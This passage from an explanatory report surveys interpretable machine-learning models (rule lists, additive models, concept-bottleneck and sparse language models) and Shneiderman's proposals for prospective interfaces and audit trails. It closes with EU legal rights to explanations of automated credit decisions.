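The same formula can produce a rule list, a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that fits the case decides it. Rudin gives an example with three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than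 130 inputs.

Finding the best list is the difficult part, because there are far too many possible lists to try one by one. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Older methods that add one condition at a time are faster but can end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough.

### Additive models and the asthma patients

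A points table has to cut each input into a few ranges. A generalized additive model learns a curve for each input instead, then adds up the heights of the curves. Some versions also include a few pairs of inputs that matter jointly:

$$\text{risk score}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $f_j$ is the curve for input $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is the joint effect of inputs $i$ and $j$, which the software can draw as a heatmap. A reader can see from each graph how much any value changes the score. In the medical models below, a score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, and one more point raises the risk to about 23%.

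A project in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. Neural networks predicted deaths most accurately. But a rule-based system trained on the same kind of data learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment greatly lowered their death rate. A hospital that relied on the rule to send asthma patients home would have denied them that treatment and put their lives at risk.

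The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else was wrong. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate model that gives each input a single weight. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could change that weight by hand.

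Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of these patients for *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. One of its 56 graphs showed asthma lowering the risk. An expert can delete that graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without retraining the model. The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk too, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which led the researchers to find that the data had no readings in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

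People reading the model could spot the fault only if they knew that asthma is dangerous for a pneumonia patient. The data cannot supply the correct curve, because they mostly show what happens to asthma patients who get intensive care. An expert who redraws the graph has to estimate the risk without that care.

Additive models can also grow too large to read. Caruana and colleagues trained a second one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had 4,456 terms. They listed the terms that added most to the risk of three patients rather than trying to examine the whole model. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top four were counts of earlier hospital stays. Often fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient, so a doctor could check a single prediction. But nobody is likely to find a fault like the asthma one among more than 4,000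 graphs unless they already know where to look.

### Prototypes and concepts

Points and curves don't work for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group built a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network has selected. For a clay-coloured sparrow, it matches the head to the head of one training sparrow and the throat to another's. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species and picks the species with the highest total. Someone checking the answer can see the matched parts, prototypes and weights that the network actually used.

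They cannot see why the network rates two parts as similar. It learns its own measure of similarity, which may not match a person's. Two throats might match because of the feathers, or because of the lighting or the blur behind them. Even Rudin writes tentatively in the sparrow caption that one prototype "seems to be comparing" heads and another "seems to consider" the abdomen and leg.

A concept bottleneck model puts a layer of named concepts between the input and the output. If the lender's model read bank statements, one part might estimate "stable income" at 0.3 and "heavy debt" at 0.8. A second part would turn those numbers into a score, usually by a weighted sum. The loan officer could check the sum and correct the income figure if the applicant's pay was steadier than the model estimated. Training such a model requires people or software to label the concepts in past cases.

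The labels can be incomplete. Training a network to predict repayment favours putting any useful information into the concept numbers, so "stable income" might also carry information about the applicant's postcode. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, and changing the number would have the predicted effect, but the label would mislead anyone who relied on it. One safeguard is to train the two parts separately, giving the second part the true labels instead of the first part's estimates.

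### Rudin's argument

Rudin's advice applies to high-stakes decisions such as bail, medical treatment and large loans. One reason for it is that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. Even an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Complicated models are also prone to input errors. If the people who fill in COMPAS's 130 or more inputs mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

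Rudin argues that an interpretable model that is just as accurate probably exists. A dataset is finite, so many different models can fit it about equally well while making different predictions for individual cases. The models whose accuracy is close to the best form what Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simpler formula could closely imitate, and so it probably includes simple models too. Rudin's evidence that these sets are often large is that very different algorithms, such as random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks, often perform about equally well on the same data.

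This argument is about what is likely, and Rudin presents it as a theory that still needs testing. For any particular dataset, a simple model may not exist, or nobody may be able to find it. The argument is also weaker for images and speech because, as Rudin acknowledges, the choice of algorithm does affect performance there.

If many equally accurate models disagree about individuals, another points table might have approved the applicant's loan. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, since experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But it also means that a perfectly faithful explanation of the lender's model does not show that the data required a refusal.

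Rudin gives two main reasons why organisations still prefer black boxes. A company that charges for each prediction would have little to sell if its model were three rules that anyone could copy. Interpretable models also take more work, because somebody who knows the field has to define what "interpretable" means there and prepare meaningful inputs. Many organisations have no analysts with that training. Rudin thinks the extra effort is worth it when a flawed model could keep someone in prison.

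Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try those methods.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart in which the most accurate kinds of model were also the least explainable. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an additive model instead. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on the competition's data, and the team's entry won a prize.

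Interpretability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

In an independent study of public-policy problems, *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained both kinds of model to predict which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The table shows their results alongside those of Caruana and colleagues. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died (or returned to hospital) than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

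| Task | Measure | Best interpretable model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | AUC | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital | AUC | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| Students failing | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Students failing | Precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| House prices | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| House prices | Precision in top quarter | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The last row is the exception. Bell and colleagues assumed that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the relevant measure was the share of the model's top quarter that really were expensive. For every 100 houses inspected, the black box would find seven more expensive ones. The overall accuracy figures don't show this difference, so a lender comparing models should use a measure that matches the decision.

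The simplest model is not always good enough. Logistic regression scored only 0.752 on the hospital returns, and only the additive model, with thousands of terms, matched the black box. The table therefore supports Rudin's view for data in rows and columns, if "interpretable" includes models too large to read in full. All the black boxes in the table combine many decision trees, and newer kinds of black box might do better.

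The evidence for images is thinner. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, but these results come from Rudin's own group, and the networks are harder to train. They are also still deep neural networks up to the prototype layer. Rudin states that no high-stakes application has yet turned out to need a complete black box, which is easier to defend if a mostly opaque network with a readable last step counts as interpretable.

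For text, models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models.

### Do people understand these models better?

Rudin's argument is mainly about whether explanations are faithful. Bell and colleagues asked whether people find the interpretable models easier to understand. They recruited 168 education workers for the student task and 168 property workers for the housing task. Each person saw one black box and one interpretable model, which was either a decision tree or a linear formula. Some of the black boxes came with SHAP explanations. Participants had to predict the model's output for a given student or house and name the input that had the most influence on the model overall.

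Black boxes and interpretable models showed no statistically significant difference on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the input at the top of the diagram was the most important, even when the instructions gave the correct ranking. In the education study, people were best at predicting the output of the black box shown without a SHAP explanation.

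The result counts less against interpretable models than it seems to. Every participant, including those given a black box, saw a ranking of the model's most important inputs, so the study compared that ranking alone with the ranking plus a diagram or formula. Sessions lasted about ten minutes, and some participants misunderstood the question about the most important input. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none.

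Still, the study shows that a formula on the screen may not be easy to use. Its tasks measured whether people knew what a model would do, which a loan officer might need to know. An auditor looking for something like the asthma fault needs to know how the model works, and a summary could easily leave that out. Even people who understand a simple model may not catch its mistakes, as Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in an experiment.

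### Language models that are interpretable by design

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attempts to build interpretable language models under five design principles. Two recent projects, one based on sparsity and the other on named concepts, show what such models can offer and what their drawbacks are.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had few connections, which made it easier to trace what it did. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary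 model that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, then carried the second neuron's value to the end of the quotation. Removing the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the model was using them.

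Another circuit determined whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure supports an explanation much more strongly than its plausibility does.

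Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose tasks that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights, far more than in ordinary models, have a meaning that can be checked one weight at a time. That may make the models easier to interpret, but it does not reduce the computing power needed to train them.

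Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built at Guide Labs, is much larger, with 8 billion parameters. It has a concept layer just before its output. The developers used software to label more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with about 33,000 named concepts. Because nobody can list every useful concept, the model also learns three times as many concepts without names. Its score for each possible token is exactly the sum of three parts:

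$$\text{score}=\text{named concepts}+\text{unnamed concepts}+\text{remainder}$$

Before the last round of training, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the combined size of these parts. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not mean that a person could read 87.6% of the reasons for an output. The developers kept the remainder because a comparison showed that removing it would harm the model's abilities too much. The names are also imperfect. Another language model rated how well each name matched the words its concept made more likely, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

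On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. It beat two ordinary models of similar size and trailed four others by 8 to 16 points. After being trained to follow instructions, it trailed three of its five competitors by 18 to 22 points on a different set of tests. Those competitors had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap is not due to interpretability alone.

A fairer test is to train the same model with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues did this and found that the layer made the models slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Their measures of interpretability also improved as the models grew. This is the best evidence that Rudin's view could extend to language, but the models were much smaller than frontier models, and in the smallest ones the concept layer made up most of the parameters, which distorts the trend.

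### What the term could mean for a frontier model

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions. For example, a developer might guarantee that the list of concepts that raised a token's score comes from the computation itself, and report how much of the score the list does not explain. Madsen and colleagues state that such a guarantee does not make the whole model understandable. The large network that calculates the concepts is still a black box, so someone could learn that the concept "credit risk" raised a token's score without learning what led the network to calculate that credit risk was relevant.

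Such a guarantee seems possible for a frontier model, if the penalty Guide Labs measured stays small at that scale. It would help reveal whether a forbidden concept had influenced an answer, unless leakage had hidden that concept under another label. But nobody could redo the decision by hand, as the loan applicant can with the points table. Steerling-8B uses up to 160 concepts for each token, so a 500-token answer could involve 80,000 separate contributions.

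Following a model's whole computation is a more distant goal. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model with their method, and they say some complex abilities may have no simple description. They hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for the same circuits in larger systems. They have also begun linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that the sparse model can explain the ordinary model's behaviour on a narrow task such as deception. That explanation would again be post hoc, so someone would have to test whether it was faithful.

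A lender can still use a frontier model without letting it decide. Rudin accepts black boxes as tools for exploring data, so a lender could use one to look for patterns and then put the useful patterns into a points table. This works for facts that fit in a table, but if an applicant sends a long letter about why they fell into debt, the lender has to ignore it, have a person read it, or rely on a black box to turn it into points.

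## What does Shneiderman object to in explainable AI, and what does he propose?

An inherently interpretable model can show the applicant exactly how the lender reached its decision, but the applicant may see this explanation only after being refused. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wants people to be able to explore a system before it decides. He works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them.

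### From software agents to human-centered AI

Shneiderman was at first enthusiastic about AI. In a 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls writing about its possibilities as a student of mathematics and physics. His views shifted when he taught data processing at a community college and saw students struggle with things that seemed obvious to him. The psychologist Richard Mayer later taught him to run experiments on people, which he used to improve programming languages and tools.

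In 1997 Shneiderman held several public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would know a user's interests and act on them without waiting for instructions. He defended direct manipulation, in which the screen shows the available objects and actions, the user chooses an action, and the result appears at once. Someone who drags a file to the trash sees it go in and can usually take it out again, so they don't need an explanation of what happened.

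*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) calls this debate canonical and links it to the thousands of start-ups and large technology companies that advertised AI agents in 2025. It also cites Clippy, Microsoft's cartoon office assistant, as an example of an overzealous agent that frustrated its users.

Shneiderman's later work tries to show that people can keep control of highly automated systems. Engineers often rank systems on one scale, where more automation means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats automation and control as two separate scales, so a design can be high on both. A digital camera's software, for example, does much of the work while the photographer decides what picture to take. He still favors computer control for some devices. The slides for his talk *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021) give airbags and pacemakers as examples,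 and leave bicycles and pianos to human mastery.

His book *Human-Centered AI* followed in February 2022. On its companion web page, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) distinguishes research that imitates human behaviour from research that builds useful applications. He thinks designers are wrong to apply lessons from the first to the second, for instance by making a product act like a colleague when its users would rather have a predictable tool. He argues that people who use automation at work are responsible for the results, so they must be able to anticipate what it will do.

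### The objection to explaining afterwards

Shneiderman supports explainable AI. In 2018 he told Communications of the ACM that an AI decision "must be explainable to people", including non-experts, and that an explainable algorithm is more likely to be effective. In a 2021 essay, he called support for explainable AI vital because people need to understand a decision before they can seek redress for it, but he described preventing the need for explanations as "a still better approach". In an article for Communications of the ACM the same year, he called exploration "a useful complementary approach" to local and global explanations. Chromik and Butz, who reviewed explanation interfaces in 2021, understand him to see such interfaces as a building block of human-centered AI.

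Shneiderman explained his objection most fully on the podcast Experiencing Data, while he was working on the book. With post-hoc methods such as LIME and Shapley values, a person gets a result, is surprised by it, and only then asks what happened. He found the idea appealing but had not seen "too many success stories". He had looked for years for good user interfaces for post-hoc explanations before he found one. He said that even DARPA's programme had not properly worked out what its explanations should look like on the screen, although its call for proposals had asked for interfaces.

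Shneiderman's objection differs from Rudin's, which is that post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the model. His would apply even if every explanation were accurate, because the explanation would come after the person was confused and might be hard to use. For example, a points table printed at the bottom of a refusal letter would satisfy Rudin but not Shneiderman, because the applicant would see it only after being refused.

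The evidence he offers is one expert's search for good examples, which is weaker than a systematic review.

### Trying things out before the decision

Shneiderman instead proposes prospective interfaces, which let users explore inputs and likely results before a decision is made. His slides show a post-hoc report on a mortgage loan next to a prospective interface for the same kind of loan.

The refused applicant might read in the letter that high debt and a short time in the job lowered the score to 0.2. With a prospective interface, the applicant could adjust a slider for each factor before applying and see how the score changes. Moving either slider alone would leave the score too low, but moving both would bring approval. The applicant might then wait a year and pay off some debt first.

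Each score on this display is the model's actual output for the settings the applicant has tried, provided the lender connects the sliders to the model it really uses. If the sliders run a simplified copy instead, the display is another post-hoc explanation and may be unfaithful to the real model.

Some companies already offer something similar. Microsoft's design example *NerdWallet* describes a consumer-finance site that calculates whether a user would do better to rent or buy a home. The user can change the house price, the rent, the interest rate and the number of years, and compare the results.

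Prospective interfaces can also divide a long process into steps. Shneiderman's examples on the podcast are the tax program TurboTax and Amazon's checkout, which he says has seven steps. At each step of the checkout, users can see what has happened and go back to change something, so they are less likely to be surprised at the end.

These examples are easier than the loan because the designers of a checkout or a tax program know the rules that turn the entries into a total, so they can show each step of the calculation. If the lender uses a black box, the designers can split the form into steps but can't show the steps of the calculation, so the applicant still sees only the entries and the decision.

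Sliders also help most when people can act on what they learn. Shneiderman accepts that exploration works best when users can control and change the inputs, and that other approaches are needed when they can't, in his 2020 governance article *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (quoted in reading notes on *Questioning the AI*). For example, an applicant can reduce a debt but can't undo last year's missed payment, and a defendant whose risk score depends on age and past offences can change almost nothing.

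### A flight recorder for auditors

Shneiderman proposes that systems keep an audit trail, a record of their inputs, actions and outputs, so that auditors can reconstruct what the system did when something went wrong. He compares it to the flight recorders that investigators use after a plane crash, and his slogan is a "flight data recorder for every robot".

For each application, the lender's audit trail might store the completed form, the version of the model, the score, and whether the loan officer overrode it. Suppose a clerk types an extra zero in the debt field, the model scores the application at 0.2, and the officer notices the mistake before refusing the loan. Nobody is harmed, but Shneiderman wants organisations to record and study near misses like this one as well as failures. If the same mistake appears in the log fifty times in a month, the lender can redesign the form.

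Audit trails are one of 15 recommendations that Shneiderman makes at three levels.

| Level | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Team | Audit trails and analysis tools; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
| Organisation | Leadership commitment to safety; hiring and training for safety; reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
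| Industry | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurance; civil society organisations; professional organisations and research institutes |

Explanation is only one item on this list, and much of the checking he recommends does not require anyone to understand individual decisions. Because a learned model depends heavily on its training data, he wants teams to collect different datasets for each context of use and test the model on many benchmark tasks. To test for bias, meaning unequal treatment of groups, he suggests that teams start with ready-made toolkits and also involve the people the system affects.

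For reporting, he points to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and the US Food and Drug Administration's system for adverse events. He also wants outsiders to check a company's systems. The company may know its own failures well, he said on the podcast, but outsiders have seen what went wrong elsewhere and may know of threats it has missed.

In 2021 Shneiderman and colleagues from six countries, with Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University as lead author, set out a plan for independent audits in *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence. According to *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021), an article from UMIACS, Shneiderman's institute at Maryland, the plan would have companies assess the risks to the public in advance, keep audit trails detailed enough for a forensic investigation, and face enforcement of safety requirements.

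The proposal is modeled on financial auditing. Companies would carry out assessments and audits every year, and courts and government agencies could make them compulsory and extend the requirements. Insurers could add pressure by charging lower premiums for, say, self-driving cars with documented safety records. The proposal gives the law a larger role than Shneiderman did in 2018, when he told Communications of the ACM that AI did not need new laws.

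He expects resistance from critics who consider the team practices a luxury when innovation moves so fast, and from others who doubt that companies under commercial pressure will stay committed to safety. He replies that better practices reduce injuries and costs, and that companies could publish annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight. He also thinks accounting firms' close relationships with their clients' audit committees make clients more likely to follow their advice, though this closeness could also make a firm reluctant to report a bad result.

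The comparison with aviation also has a weakness. Crash investigators can combine the flight recorder's data with what engineers know about how aircraft work, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a black-box model. The log would prove that the model gave this application 0.2 but would not contain the reason for the score, although an auditor with access to the model could rerun it with other inputs. Shneiderman presents the 15 recommendations as a way to start discussions that could lead to validated practices, and says the audit framework still needs testing and refinement.

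### Experiments on interactive explanations

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested the idea that people learn more when they can change the inputs themselves. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, they asked 199 people online to work out how an algorithm decided on applications to a US master's programme. The algorithm was a simple linear model that weighted 15 attributes, such as test scores, and sorted applicants into four groups from strong reject to strong accept.

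Some participants could change an applicant's attributes and see the resulting decision, while others could only scroll through fixed profiles. Half of each group also saw a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A separate control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then answered 12 questions about what the algorithm would do. Most people would guess from common sense that a higher grade helps an applicant, even if they had learned nothing about the model. So the researchers hid the names of three attributes and asked what would happen if their values rose.

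The control group answered between four and five questions correctly. The table shows how much each interface added.

| Interface | Extra correct answers | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable, with bar chart | 2.87 | 7.07 |
| Adjustable, without bar chart | 2.31 | 5.23 |
| Fixed profiles, with bar chart | 1.34 | 2.71* |
| Fixed profiles, without bar chart | 0.55* | 1.06* |

*Not statistically different from the control group.

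People who could change the inputs gave roughly one and a half to two more correct answers, and took four to five minutes longer. The bar chart also helped, so the results support combining exploration with a view of the model's workings. Adjustable inputs made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, but the chart did not. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart exposed complexity that people had not noticed before.

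None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm. One participant considered it reliable but was uneasy about a machine making the final decision, and another wanted to argue their case in an interview. So a lender that adds sliders to win applicants' trust may be disappointed. That wouldn't necessarily mean the sliders had failed, since a person can understand a system well and have good reasons to distrust it.

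*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) found a similar gain with a different kind of interaction. People who could explore explanations in a dialogue understood the model better than people who received static ones (p = 0.004), although the two groups had not differed significantly in how well they did by intuition. In this experiment, though, the interactive group did not feel that they understood more, and they were no more confident in their final predictions. In both experiments, people's sense of how well they understood the model did not match their actual understanding, though the mismatch took different forms.

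Understanding a model better does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports large randomised experiments in which people made predictions with an AI's help. Two tasks, each with its own dataset, were to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the third was to identify a person's profession from a short biography. Some participants could change the input and see how the AI's prediction changed, much as Shneiderman recommends.

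Interactive explanations did not improve the performance of people working with the AI on any of the tasks, but participants who had them were more likely to find the AI's help useful on both reoffending tasks. In an exploratory analysis of which facts participants considered important, those with interactive explanations were more likely to fixate on age and race, and less likely to identify the inputs that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues conclude that interactive explanations might reinforce existing biases. One possible reason is that people who choose what to vary start with what they already believe matters.

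The two main experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different tasks. Cheng and colleagues asked people to predict an algorithm's output, while Liu and colleagues asked them to predict real outcomes. Sliders seem to help with the first task, which is the one an applicant has when they want to know what score to expect. A loan officer deciding whether to override a score has the second task, since they need to predict whether the applicant will repay, and here the evidence offers little support for Shneiderman's proposal. Cheng and colleagues used a linear model, the easiest kind to learn by trial and error, so the gain from sliders might be smaller with a neural network.

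Exploration may suit decisions that have no single correct answer. *WhatIf* (2026) tested a tool that lets policy experts explore large simulations populated by language-model agents. The experts used it together to compare alternatives and question unexpected behaviour rather than find one best plan. They gave it an average of 70.7 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. They valued exploring together, but their ratings of how well they could interpret individual agents varied more. These opinions about the tool do not show that the experts made better policy.

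### What sliders leave out

Sliders show how the score changes with the inputs, but not why. Suppose a hospital added such controls to the pneumonia model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. A doctor who ticked "asthma" would see the predicted risk fall and might suspect a problem, but the screen wouldn't show that asthma patients had died less often because they received intensive care.

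Users also see the model's output only for the settings they try. Fifteen inputs with ten settings each allow a million billion combinations, and an arbitrarily complex model could behave differently at combinations between any two the user has tested.

Shneiderman can reply that this is why he calls exploration a complement. He wants visualisations and explanations "built in, rather than added on", and he approvingly quotes the researchers Weld and Bansal's advice that users should be able to keep drilling down until they are satisfied. The admissions experiment supports him, since people did best with adjustable inputs and a bar chart together. But the bar chart was easy to draw because the model was linear. With a black box, users who drilled down would have to rely on the post-hoc methods whose faithfulness is in doubt.

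Sliders are harder to use with images and free text, which have no short list of named inputs. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tried interactive explanations for a model that recognises birds in photographs, and 20 participants found its counterfactuals useful for understanding the model's reasoning at a high level. One thought they helped in building rules about how changes to the input affect the output. Some wanted to go beyond the single image and explore other birds. This is encouraging for Shneiderman's approach, but participants' opinions that the counterfactuals helped are weaker evidence than a test of what they had learned. The paper also recommends a static view that is sufficient at first, so that people can choose whether to interact.

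A display that helps honest applicants also helps dishonest ones, who can move the savings slider until the score passes 0.5 and then put that savings figure on the form. Applicants can also exploit the model without lying. If people who applied in the morning happened to repay more often in the past, a model might give morning applications higher scores. Once applicants learn this from the sliders, they can all apply in the morning without becoming any more likely to repay.

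Shneiderman acknowledges that AI systems operate among "malicious actors", and says that one benefit of independent oversight is knowledge of such threats. He would probably reply that the lender should verify what applicants report and check the audit trail for suspicious patterns, such as a cluster of applications just above the threshold. Verification would catch the false savings figure. The effect of applying in the morning is a fault in the model, and hiding the sliders would only conceal it.

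### Chatbots and agents

Shneiderman has extended his proposal to language models. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), an email to his discussion group, he describes a talk he gave in March 2026 about how people search for information. Users would begin with a request in ordinary language, and a control panel would then show them options such as goals, tones and formats, which they could select with buttons, menus and sliders. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. People find it easier to recognise an option on the screen than to remember that it exists.

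Such a panel could prevent poor answers that result from users not knowing what they can ask for. It would not show how the model arrived at its answer. Shneiderman believes it would lead people to take on more ambitious tasks, but he has not yet reported an experiment. Chirag Shah, a researcher who corresponded with him about the talk, suggested a competition to design a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box.

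Shah also questioned Shneiderman's view that AI is only a tool, or at most a "supertool". "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know," Shah wrote, but AI systems do, and they can also weaken people's motivation to learn and make it unclear who is accountable. Shah accepted that these systems have no agency, but thought companies deploy them as if they did.

Agents are the hardest case for a prospective interface, because they take many steps without a user watching. If an agent chooses a lender, fills in the form and submits it, the applicant may never see the sliders. Shneiderman answers that no device is truly autonomous, since somebody owns it, starts it, stops it and notices when it performs badly. He wants that person to have a control panel that shows what the system is doing and what is going wrong, and cites as an example the control rooms where NASA staff oversee the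 Mars rovers.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) agrees that agents will always need human oversight, because failure is normal for them. But it warns that overseeing them is neither easy nor natural, and that users can do it only if builders deliberately give them the means. Someone who asks an agent to find a loan may have only a phone and a few spare minutes, without the room of operators that a rover has.

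The person would have to rely on the audit trail for actions that nobody watched, and so would again find out afterwards. Dix, Turchi and Wilson (2025), in *Towards Explainable User Interfaces*, argue that complex applications often confuse people even when the design is excellent, and that agents can make this worse by changing the interface on their own. They conclude that every user interface needs to be explainable, whether or not it contains AI.

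## What explanations do laws and regulators require?

Several laws can require a lender to explain why it refused a loan. The duties differ mainly in who receives the explanation. Applicants can usually demand reasons, and professional users can expect instructions, but generally only a public authority can demand an explanation of how the model works internally.

### What an applicant can demand in the EU

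The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 lets anyone subject to such a decision request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

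Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that phrase gave people a right to have their own decision explained. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that it does. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent a score that showed very good credit. That reply could hardly be a faithful account of an assessment that had led to a refusal.

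An expert advising the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose far more: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data would receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the answer.

The CJEU did not go that far, but it held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. CK must be able to understand which personal data the company used, and the company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

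The word "actually" makes this a requirement of faithfulness. The Court's suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell the refused applicant that it had used their debt and time in their current job, and that it would have approved the loan if they had owed less and been in the job longer. If it had also used the applicant's postcode, it would have to disclose that too. But the judgment does not specify which changes an organisation must report, so a lender could pick the ones that make it look best.

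Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

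The right has a gap, because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the lender automatically refuses everyone who scores below 0.5, the applicant is covered. If a loan officer decides after considering the score alongside other evidence, the lender can argue that the applicant is not covered. A 2023 ruling, SCHUFA, narrowed the gap for scores that lenders buy from other companies. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

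Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, goes further by giving people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision, provided the organisation bases that decision on a high-risk system's output. The systems it covers are listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

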